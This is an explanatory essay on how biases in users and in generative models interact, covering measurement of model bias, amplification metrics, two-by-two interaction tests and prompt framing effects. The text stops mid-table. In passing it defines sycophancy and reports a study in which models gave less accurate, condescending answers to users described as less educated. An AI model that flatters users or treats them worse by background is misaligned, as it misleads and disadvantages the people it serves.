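# How user bias and model bias combine in generative AI

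## Where bias enters when a person uses a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a prompt. The prompt usually comes from a person who wants to do something with the output, such as send a letter, settle a question or choose between job applicants. Bias can come from the model or the user. Model bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs, measured against a stated standard such as equal treatment or real-world proportions. User bias is a systematic tilt in the judgement of the person who writes the prompt or acts on the output, whether a social prejudice or a general error of reasoning.

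User bias and model bias can interact several times in one conversation. Their effects may add up, cancel out, or compound, which means that the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Telling these outcomes apart requires experiments designed for the purpose, as well as some knowledge of how a model becomes biased and where a person uses judgement.

### How a model learns and answers

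Programmers train a language model on examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and that training adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes.

A text model learns to predict what comes next. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After training on a vast number of sentences, it gives a high probability to "right", some probability to "around" or "back", and almost none to words that do not fit. To generate text, the model estimates the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens so far. It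 picks one with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

This procedure does not separate grammatical patterns from social ones. If the training text mostly calls nurses "she" and engineers "he", a model that predicts the text well will do the same. OpenAI filters out hate speech before training, but such a filter is not designed to remove an ordinary sentence about a nurse and her bag.

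After pre-training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters commonly see longer answers as more helpful and can prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. Some ratings may not reflect a stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore partly determines what counts as a good answer before anyone uses the model.

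When a person types a message, the chat program places it after the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, and the model continues from there. Every word of the prompt is an input to the prediction, including the words that carry the writer's assumptions. Because the output is partly random, the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

### Three meanings of "bias"

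Statisticians use "bias" to mean a systematic departure from a standard, without implying blame. The standard has to be explicit. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women. A model that makes nine in ten of its fictional nurses women is unbiased relative to the real proportions but heavily biased relative to an even split.

A psychologist is more likely to mean an error of reasoning by "bias". The standard example is confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and weighing evidence so that it supports what one already believes. It can affect a choice of shares or a diagnosis as easily as an opinion about a social group. Models make reasoning errors too. Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet problems that call for Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The models did about as well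 as people, but they then condemned a hypothetical person who had reasoned by the same rule, and did so more than people do.

In everyday and legal speech, bias means prejudice or discrimination, that is, thinking worse of people or treating them worse because of the group they belong to. It often accompanies the other two kinds of bias, but not always. For example, a recruiter who overrates whichever application she reads first makes a reasoning error, but it hurts a different person each time rather than a particular group.

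Experiments differ in which kind of bias they measure. Those that reword a question without changing the facts test for errors of reasoning, as do most tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. Studies that give people slanted hiring advice usually measure discrimination in the final choices, even when the cause is an error such as trusting the machine too much. Studies that expose people to biased output and test them afterwards tend to measure a statistical tilt in their judgements, which may or may not amount to prejudice. Studies that retrain a model on model-written data also use a statistical measure, which is how far the proportions in the model's output drift.

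### How biased current models are

Direct tests no longer find much bias in models, but indirect tests find more. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes.

*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) explains a study that Lee and Lai published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on how models work through a task. The study adapts the implicit association test (IAT), a timed sorting task that scores how strongly a person links a social group with an attribute. People sort words or pictures so that White faces share a side of the screen with good things and Black faces with bad things. Then the pairing flips, and most people slow down. Lee and Lai gave a version of the task to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and counted the tokens in those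 steps instead of measuring response time. The models used more tokens on pairings that defied common stereotypes than on pairings that confirmed them.

The instructions in such a task specify the correct sorting, so a model can sort every word correctly and still show the effect. Extra tokens suggest that the model learned an association from data, but they do not establish that it would treat anyone unfairly. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of that connection in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. All ten models they tested showed implicit associations of this kind, and stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

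It is less clear whether reasoning reduces bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) asked models to assign a name such as Ben or Julia to each word in a list, half of it about careers and half about family, and used similar lists for fourteen other stereotypes. The score is the share of career words assigned to Ben, plus the share of family words assigned to Julia, minus 1. A full stereotype scores 1, an even allocation 0 and a full reversal −1. With reasoning off, the four model families averaged between 0.41 and 0.59. Turning reasoning on cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction from step-by-step reasoning.

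*StereoTales* comes closer to ordinary use, because it asks for stories. Le Jeune and colleagues combined 79 character traits with 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, which makes 2,844 prompts. They put these to 23 models in ten languages and collected about 650,000 stories. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and a set of three small models, at least two of them also among the 23 story-writers, then read off whatever further traits the story supplied. For a fixed trait *a* and a supplied trait *b*, the measure is

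Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b).

Lift measures how many times more common an attribute is in one group of characters than among all characters. If 10% of non-binary characters work in the arts but 5% of all characters do, the lift is 2. The researchers kept pairs of attributes that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a significance test, then asked 247 people in the UK whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the raters judged harmful, about 15% of all the associations found. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters creative jobs. Twelve made characters in business, finance or law disproportionately Jewish, and three disproportionately gave women administrative work.

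These counts might be lower for a plain request for a story, because the study's prompt asks for one that reveals the character's background and so invites the details being counted. The raters also took a broad view of harm. Their list includes the link from poor health to disability, which all 23 models produced and which the raters themselves thought common in real life. But the panel was 90% White and entirely British, so it will have missed stereotypes that harm people elsewhere.

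What the user writes affects the bias in the output. Roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages tested. Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Some of the best evidence on bias in decisions about real people comes from hiring, and it is mixed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name, asking for a yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a wider gap than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with American employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured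 Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model, and a one-word answer is very different from the discussion a recruiter might have with a chatbot, but the results show that model bias does not always favour the groups that have traditionally been favoured.

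In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, most of them older, estimated salaries for these versions, each playing both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Part of this gap came from wording, since the male versions also used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female ones "empathetic". When the adjectives were the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the expert. DeepSeek models, though perhaps not the same version, were also in the interview study, where they favoured women by 2.12 points even though they estimated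 higher pay for men in this one.

### One recruiter, four roles

Suppose a recruiter pastes forty applications for a junior analyst post into a chatbot and asks for a shortlist of five. Her own judgement plays four roles in the process.

A recruiter's bias can first enter through the prompt she writes. She might ask for the five strongest candidates and list the skills the job needs. Or she might ask for people who would "fit in with a young, hungry team" and add that applicants with career breaks rarely stay. The second prompt contains a view about age and, in practice, probably one about mothers. The model then generates its shortlist based on that text. Keita and colleagues found that male-coded adjectives in a résumé raised the salary estimate in every case they tested. They did not test a recruiter's own remarks, but those also reach the model through the prompt.

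When the shortlist arrives with a few lines of reasons for each name, the user has to judge it, and confirmation bias can affect her judgment. She may look hard at the one name that surprises her and accept the four she expected with little scrutiny. She can also repeat the request, which may produce a different list. If she keeps asking until the result looks right, she is selecting by her own taste, even if each list was fair.

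Bias can also enter when she decides whom to invite, because she can approve of the list and still depart from it. She may show automation bias, which means following a machine's advice even when other information suggests it is wrong. Or she may show algorithm aversion, which means discounting the advice even when following it would give better results. She may also show selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it matches one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. For example, she might accept the chatbot's view of the candidates she already favoured and overrule it on the rest. Her bias can then turn an even-handed shortlist into a lopsided set of interviews.

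Her last role, which she may not notice, is as a source of future data. If she uses a personal account, her conversation may help to train later models unless she opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even if she has opted out, clicking the thumbs-up button can release the whole conversation for training. OpenAI does not train on content from business accounts unless the customer agrees. If she drafts a job advertisement with the chatbot and posts it on a public website, a developer can collect the text, so model output can also return as training material by this slower path.

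The model could also be biased against the recruiter. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that put short biographies of the user before test questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers, and more often condescending ones, when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a home outside the United States. On this evidence, a recruiter who writes imperfect English might get a poorer shortlist than a colleague who makes the same request. That would be seriously unfair to her, but it would be model bias, since it requires no prejudice or faulty reasoning on her part. User bias is in how she judges the forty applicants, and it combines with model bias only where that judgement affects her prompt, how she reads the answer, whom she invites or the data she leaves behind.

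## What it means for two biases to amplify each other

Researchers use the words "amplify" and "compound" for several different comparisons. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models amplify bias and don't just reproduce it, because their output exaggerates tendencies in the training data. It adds that biases "compound across generations" of models. The first claim compares a model with its training data, and the second compares a model with its successor. Both could be true even if a prejudiced recruiter and a prejudiced model did no more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Finding out whether they do more harm requires a different comparison and more strictly defined terms.

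### Terms and the evidence each one needs

A model inherits a bias when it reproduces one already in its data, and amplifies it when its output is more biased than that data. Suppose women make up 66% of the people cooking in a set of training photographs. A model that labels 66% of the cooks in similar new photographs as women has inherited the bias, while one that labels 84% of them as women has amplified it. Bias can also be amplified relative to a person's own judgement, as when a manager who would shortlist men 60% of the time unaided does so 70% of the time with a chatbot's help.

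When two biases act on the same decision, their joint effect can equal the sum of their separate effects (addition) or exceed it (compounding). It can also be smaller than the sum, even when both biases push in the same direction. This happens easily when a user already agrees with most of a model's choices, because the model then has few decisions left to change.

The biases cancel out when they push in opposite directions. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, so a recruiter with the opposite preference might end up inviting equal numbers from each group. Individual choices can still be unfair, because the applicants who benefit from the model's bias may not be the ones harmed by the recruiter's.

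A biased model amplifies a biased user's bias if it moves her further from an even split. This doesn't necessarily mean that the two biases compound. The model might have moved a neutral user at least as far, in which case the biased user's own bias did not strengthen the model's influence.

### Measuring a model against its data

The early measures of amplification came from research on image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity and for who performs it. For an activity *o* and a gender *g*, their bias score is

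b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of photographs that combine the activity with that gender, and the sum runs over all the genders in the labels (here, men and women). The score is simply a share, such as 0.66 for women among cooks. The researchers calculated it once from the training data, as b\*, and once from the model's labels for new photographs, as b̃. The mean amplification is

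(1 / |O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], over all pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1 / |G|,

where |O| is the number of activities and |G| the number of genders. The condition on the right selects the majority gender for each activity. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.66 = 0.18 to the sum. Across 212 activities the average was 0.050, although fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Activities in which one gender already had a share above 0.7 averaged 0.072.

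A model can amplify bias in this way just by guessing well. If two-thirds of cooks are women and the cook's face is hidden, "woman" is the best guess, and a model that always makes the best guess will turn a two-thirds majority into a larger one. Zhao and colleagues describe the extreme case, a simple classifier that is most accurate when it always predicts the more common label. A text model that samples its next word doesn't have to do this, because it can write "she" in two-thirds of its stories about cooks.

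Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the original formula could get the direction of a bias wrong. In their example from COCO, another set of photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used, men make up 56% of the people who appear with an oven, so the formula treats the oven as a male object. But men are about 71% of all the people in the collection, so ovens are actually associated with women. The model strengthened that association, lowering the male share for ovens by 10 percentage points, and the formula counted the change as a reduction in bias.

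The formula also merges two different errors. A model might see a man and wrongly report a keyboard, or it might see a keyboard and wrongly report a man. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement separates them:

BiasAmp→ = (1 / (|A| · |T|)) Σ [y · Δ + (1 − y) · (−Δ)],

where the sum runs over every group *a* and every task *t*, such as recognising a keyboard. The value of y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than chance would produce, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a) · P(t), and 0 otherwise. Δ is the change between the data and the model's predictions, which carry a hat:

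- Δ = P(t̂ | a) − P(t | a), if the person's group affects what the model reports about the task
- Δ = P(â | t) − P(a | t), if the task affects what the model reports about the person

Because of y, the score rises whenever the model strengthens a link in the data, whether that link is positive or negative.

The separation matters when someone wants to fix the model. In COCO, men were 70% of the people with keyboards in the data and 83% in the model's predictions. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model reported keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, but reported men too often in photographs of keyboards. The fault was therefore in how the model recognised gender. It labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%, and adjusting one cut-off to correct this reduced the original amplification score for the whole dataset from 0.040 to 0.001.

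Both formulas compare a model with its data. Neither has a term for the person who writes a prompt or acts on an answer, so a high score can't show that user bias and model bias strengthen each other.

A low score doesn't prove fairness either, because a model that copies biased data perfectly scores zero. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, yet the tool wrongly classed people as high risk at very different rates in the two racial groups they compared. In simulations, *DPA* (2024) found that the directional score also stays at zero when the dataset is balanced, however biased the model's predictions are.

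### How the baseline can create apparent amplification

Whether an output counts as amplified depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky asked FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to choose pronouns for sentences about occupations, then compared the same answers with three baselines. Amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the training text, and −0.125, a reduction in bias, against American labour statistics. An even split is the right baseline for someone who wants equal representation, and the training text is the right one for someone who wants to know what the training did.

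Even after choosing the training data as the baseline, researchers have to decide which part of it to use. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared images from Stable Diffusion, a program that draws pictures from a written description, with its training images and their captions. They chose 62 occupations and four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each combination. For each occupation, they defined amplification as

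|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. In their example of engineers, women make up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

Amplification averaged 12.57 points across all occupations when the comparison included any training image whose caption named the occupation. But more than half of those captions mentioned the person's gender, which the prompts never did. Caption writers mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics gave the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Many of the women in the training images therefore had captions unlike the prompts. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

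Captions and prompts could also refer to different things. A caption containing "president" might describe the head of a business association, but the program usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions closer to the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
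|---|---|
| Short prompts with any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Short prompts with captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 |
| Captions used as prompts, with the same captions | 0.68 |

The final figure slightly understates the program's amplification because it includes captions that mention gender. When a caption mentions a woman, the program draws a woman almost every time, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions that did not mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Matching captions to short prompts also left some amplification, 8.72 points for prompts that began "A portrait photo of" but only 1.11 points for those that began "A photo of the face of".

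Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a man in nine pictures out of ten, whichever baseline a researcher uses. The choice of baseline does affect the explanation, because most of the apparent amplification came from differences between how people write captions and how they write prompts. A short prompt isn't evidence of user bias, since an unprejudiced person could write one. But the skew in the output still depends partly on the user's words, even in an experiment designed to compare a model with its data.

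### The two-by-two test

A test for compounding needs at least four conditions, because the user and the model can each be biased or neutral. In a hypothetical study, researchers might ask recruiters to choose between equally qualified applicants from groups A and B, and count how often they choose A.

| | Neutral model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 50% | 80% |
| Biased user | 70% | 90% |

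Statisticians describe the comparison as a test for interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the other. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from the joint effect and subtract the two separate effects:

(p₁₁ − p₀₀) − [(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₀₁ − p₀₀)] = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

Here p₁₁ is the share who choose A when the user and the model are both biased, p₁₀ is the share when only the user is, p₀₁ is the share when only the model is, and p₀₀ is the share when neither is. A positive result means compounding, zero means addition, and a negative result means the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In the example, user bias adds 20 percentage points and model bias adds 30, so the share for A would be 100% if the effects were additive. The observed share is 90%, so the interaction is −10 points.

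That answer depends on measuring effects in percentage points. Many statistical analyses instead use odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of choosing A are 1 when user and model are both neutral, 70/30 = 2.33 when only the user is biased, and 80/20 = 4 when only the model is biased. Adding effects on the logarithm of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds ratios, which gives odds of 2.33 × 4 = 9.33, or a probability of 9.33/10.33 = 90.3%. An observed 90% is therefore almost exactly what addition on this scale would produce.

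The result changes again when measured by group B's share. User bias alone cuts that share from 50% to 30%, or 0.6 times the original, and model bias alone cuts it to 20%, or 0.4 times. Multiplying the two gives 0.24 times the original share, or 12%. With both biases present, group B gets 10%, which is less than 12%, so by this standard the two biases compound.

| Scale | Share for A if the effects add | What an observed 90% means |
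|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 100% | Less than additive |
| Log-odds | 90.3% | Additive |
| Logarithm of group B's share | 88% | Compounding |

The same kind of disagreement can occur in real data. In a lung cancer example from VanderWeele and Knol, the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone, and 4.50% for both. Adding the separate increases gives a risk of about 1.5%, far below the observed 4.50%, while multiplying the risk ratios gives about 5.8%, which is above it. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive or multiplicative scale, or both. A claim that two biases "interact" is therefore almost uninformative unless it specifies the scale.

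The right scale depends on the question. *Issues With Interactions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) shows this with simulated data on a company's mentoring scheme. Mentoring lowered the chance of quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% for staff on site and from 4.5% to 1.1% for remote staff. The drop in percentage points was larger on site, but the proportional drop was larger among remote staff. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should look at percentage points, because they measure how many resignations mentoring prevents per person.

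Percentage points are usually also the better choice for measuring harm to job applicants, because they convert directly into numbers of people. In 1,000 of the invented decisions, group B would get 500 places from neutral users with a neutral model. The group loses 200 of those places with user bias alone, 300 with model bias alone, and 400 with both. Log-odds are more useful for measuring how strongly each bias shifts an underlying preference, since that preference can keep growing after the share of choices has almost reached its limit.

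Nobody can choose group A more than 100% of the time, so with the invented figures no possible result could show compounding in percentage points. A better design would leave more room below 100%. If the shares were 10% with no bias, 15% with user bias alone and 20% with model bias alone, adding the two effects would give 25%, and a higher share with both biases would be evidence of compounding.

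A good test also needs many participants, because random error in each of the four percentages adds to the error in the interaction. With 100 independent decisions per condition, the margin of error for the interaction in the invented example would be about 17 percentage points, so a shortfall of 10 points could easily be chance. Rohrer and Arslan cite evidence that claims about interactions replicate less often than other findings in psychology, and note that detecting an effect that is merely weaker in one group takes surprisingly large samples.

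User bias is also harder to control than model bias. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a biased model, but they can't assign anyone a lifelong prejudice. They can measure prejudice beforehand and compare people who score high and low, although those people may also differ in age, job or how much they trust computers. Or they can create a temporary bias by giving half the participants misleading information. This allows a fair comparison, but a belief formed ten minutes ago may not work like one held for years.

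A neutral model can also change decisions. If its advice corrects some of a biased user's mistakes, she will look less biased with it than without it. To find out whether people would be better off without the model, researchers need an extra condition in which participants decide unaided, or at least a record of what participants thought before they saw the advice.

### Compound human-AI bias

*Beyond Isolation* (von Felten, 2025) argues that researchers have mostly studied human bias and AI bias separately, and calls for work on "compound human-AI bias". The idea is broader than compounding in the strict sense because it covers both a biased system that strengthens a person's error and a well-calibrated system that reduces it.

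*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that followed the proposal. It studied base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The paper illustrates this with breast cancer screening. If 10 in 1,000 women have the disease, a test might detect 8 of them but also give a positive result for 99 healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive would then have cancer, but even doctors often guess a much higher percentage.

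Forty-six adults in the UK looked at lists of symptoms and decided whether each fictional patient had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. They learned beforehand that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. On each trial they gave a first answer, saw a computer's diagnosis and could then change their minds. They each completed 60 trials with each of two diagnostic tools, which were simple statistical classifiers, not generative AI. One tool's training data contained equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while about 90% of the cases in the other's training data were dengue. The researchers selected the trials so that each tool was right exactly half the time.

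The balanced tool's advice lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21%, while the unbalanced tool's advice raised them by about 58%. Over the course of the trials, the answers participants gave before seeing any advice also shifted, away from dengue with the balanced tool and toward it with the unbalanced one. The researchers conclude that the unbalanced tool amplified base rate neglect and that the balanced tool reduced it.

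The doubling is good evidence that a tool's bias affects its users, but weak evidence that the two biases compound. It comes from comparing the two tools before and after advice, so it shows an interaction between receiving advice and the tool's bias. A person who paid perfect attention to base rates might also have moved towards dengue after a computer repeatedly suggested it. The experiment had no comparison group of neutral users, so it filled only part of the two-by-two table.

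It is also unclear how biased the participants were to begin with. Before advice, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers took this as a sign of little base rate neglect for dengue, which seems generous given how rare the participants had just learned it was. But the balanced tool's trials had an even distribution of diseases, so someone who ignored the base rates would have had a fairly accurate picture of the cases on the screen. The researchers changed their planned analysis of this part of the study and describe those tests as exploratory. They also acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could explain some of the pattern.

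Participants often rejected the unbalanced tool's advice, even when it was correct. When their first answer was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to the correct answer 12% of the time with the unbalanced tool, compared with 55% with the balanced one. When they were right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the unbalanced tool and 58% with the balanced one. Many of them seem to have noticed that the unbalanced tool diagnosed dengue too often and stopped trusting it. This distrust would tend to make the joint effect of two biases smaller than their sum. Measuring how much smaller would require a second group who use base rates well, perhaps after training, to work through the same cases with the same two tools.

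## How the wording of a prompt changes the answer

The diagnostic tools in von Felten and colleagues' experiment received the same symptoms whatever the participant believed. But a chatbot's input includes the user's words, so her bias can affect the advice before she reads it. The bias is obvious in a prompt that states an opinion, but an ordinary question can also bias the advice, even if every sentence in it is true.

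### Slanted questions without opinions

Suppose the recruiter wants advice on one applicant. She could attach the CV and the job description and write:

> "This applicant took two years off to look after a child. How well does she meet the job description, and where in our £28,000 to £36,000 range should we pitch an offer?"

Or she could attach only the CV and write:

> "This applicant took two years off to look after a child. Our last hire with a career break left after six months. How long will she need to catch up, and does £28,000 sound right?"

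The second prompt states no opinion about mothers, but "How long will she need to catch up" contains a presupposition, a claim taken for granted, that she has fallen behind. The question is also narrow, because a complete answer need not mention her strengths. The fact about the last hire is one-sided, because it leaves out anyone who came back from a break and stayed. The £28,000 is an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards itself. Without the job description, the model has to fill in what the work demands, probably from what its training data associate with such jobs.

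A language model tends to follow all of these cues. For example, the question "how long will she need?" is usually followed by a length of time. Strictly speaking, only the presupposition and the narrow question can cause a framing effect, which is a change in the answer when the facts stay the same. The story about the last hire adds a fact, so a model that gives it some weight is responding to evidence, though the evidence is weak and the recruiter chose it.

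Anchors still affect fairly recent models. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected more than 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave the models a detailed product brief and a suggested price attributed to an intern, a manager or a consulting firm. Both models moved towards the suggested price, but less so as it became harder to justify, and they largely rejected absurd prices such as $10 for a product that cost $12 to make. Removing costs and target margins from the brief barely changed the results, which is surprising because a model with less information has more reason to rely on a hint. These models resisted plausible anchors least, and the recruiter's £28,000 is a plausible figure.

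Image generators show most clearly how a model fills in missing details. Some use a language model to expand the user's prompt before drawing anything. In an example from *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), the language model expanded "a cab driver" into a description of a man with a "weathered face" and a worn leather jacket. Users often leave such details open. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity when they described the picture they expected from a prompt. A user who already pictured a man will see nothing to correct when the program draws one.

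### Questions that name an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a model's answer depends on which answer the question mentions. Its benchmark, FramingQA, covers 756 situations from law, medicine, finance and robotics, each asked about in many wordings, for a total of 54,756 questions. In one situation, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and needs to know whom to file the claim against. The correct category is "courts". The researchers could ask "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?" In the paper's illustration, the model answers yes to all three.

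The main tests used nine open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion weights. As a neutral baseline, the models answered multiple-choice questions that listed four options without favouring any, and got 55% to 62% right. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the wording favoured the right answer and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. Model size made a large difference. When the question simply named an option, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84% of the time if the option was correct and 34% if it wasn't, compared with 67% and 61% for the 70-billion-weight version. The much larger models that most people now use may therefore be less sensitive to this kind of wording, but Kim and colleagues didn't test any of them on these questions.

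In one study, adding a one-sided premise to a neutral question mattered much less than naming an answer. With a misleading premise, the models' accuracy was between 67% and 85%, higher than with no premise. The premises therefore probably didn't mislead the models much, perhaps because many drew attention to useful details. Whatever the reason, the result is poor evidence that one-sided facts are harmless.

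Kim and colleagues found that no model answered every yes/no version of even one situation correctly. This is a strict test, because each situation had about 63 yes/no versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would answer a complete set correctly only 4% of the time. The average accuracy on yes/no questions is more worrying, at between 52% and 61%, when guessing would give about 50%. However, the models had to answer within a few tokens, so they had no chance to reason first.

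A prompt can also change the answer by presenting a plan as old or new. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that tested 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts on subjects including cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When the researchers asked whether to proceed with a plan, the answer was yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. A general tendency to answer yes can't explain the gap, since yes was the favourable answer in both cases. Some of the gap may be reasonable, because dropping a policy has drawbacks and an existing one has usually survived some scrutiny.

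People have a similar preference even when the two options are identical. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) describes an experiment in which a large, nationally representative sample evaluated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it already existed. A recruiter attached to her usual interview process may therefore describe it to a model as established practice and get an endorsement it would not have received as a new proposal. Her bias and the model's would both favor the existing process, but neither study tested how the two biases combine.

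Some framing effects in models have no human counterpart. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models' advice on moral dilemmas depended on whether the question was worded so that a given choice meant answering "yes" or "no", while human answers did not. A user would have little reason to guard against this effect, because it wouldn't happen with a human adviser.

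### A biased message compared with a neutral one

Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, varied what the user says before asking for a decision. They studied nine biases, nearly all of them errors of reasoning rather than social prejudices, such as the planning fallacy (underestimating how long something will take or what it will cost) and the bandwagon effect (believing something because many others do). For each bias, they took decision problems from an existing benchmark, where every problem has a neutral version and a version designed to bring out the bias. A language model then wrote messages about these problems in the role of a user with one of the same nine biases. Pairing each bias in the problems with each bias in the messages gives 81 combinations, with 300 prompts for each, or 24,300 prompts in total.

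They tested eight models in three conditions:

- No user turn: the model sees only the decision problem.
- Neutral user turn: the user first sends a message with no particular bias.
- Biased user turn: the user first sends a message that expresses one of the nine biases.

The bias score compares the model's answers to the two versions of a problem:

m = k · (|Δ₁| − |Δ₂|) / max(|Δ₁|, |Δ₂|).

Here Δ₁ is the distance between the model's answer to the neutral version and a reference answer, and Δ₂ is the same distance for the slanted version. The factor k is 1 or −1, depending on which direction counts as biased in that problem. If the two answers miss their reference answers by 2 and 10, the size of the score is 8/10 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the slanted version did not change the size of the error.

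Writing m∅, mₙ and m_b for the scores with no turn, a neutral turn and a biased turn, Weerasekara and colleagues define three effects:

- Presence effect: |mₙ| − |m∅|, the change from adding any message at all
- Content effect: |m_b| − |mₙ|, the change from making that message biased
- Total effect: |m_b| − |m∅|, the sum of the other two

Llama 3.1 8B's bias score averaged 0.350 with no user turn, 0.436 with a neutral turn and 0.401 with a biased turn. Adding a neutral turn raised the score by 0.086 (the presence effect), and making that turn biased lowered it by 0.035 (the content effect), for a total effect of 0.051. A study that compared only the no-turn and biased-turn conditions would have wrongly concluded that the user's bias made the model more biased.

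| Model | No turn | Neutral turn | Presence effect | Biased turn | Content effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | +0.086 | 0.401 | −0.035 | +0.051 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | +0.061 | 0.446 | −0.039 | +0.022 |
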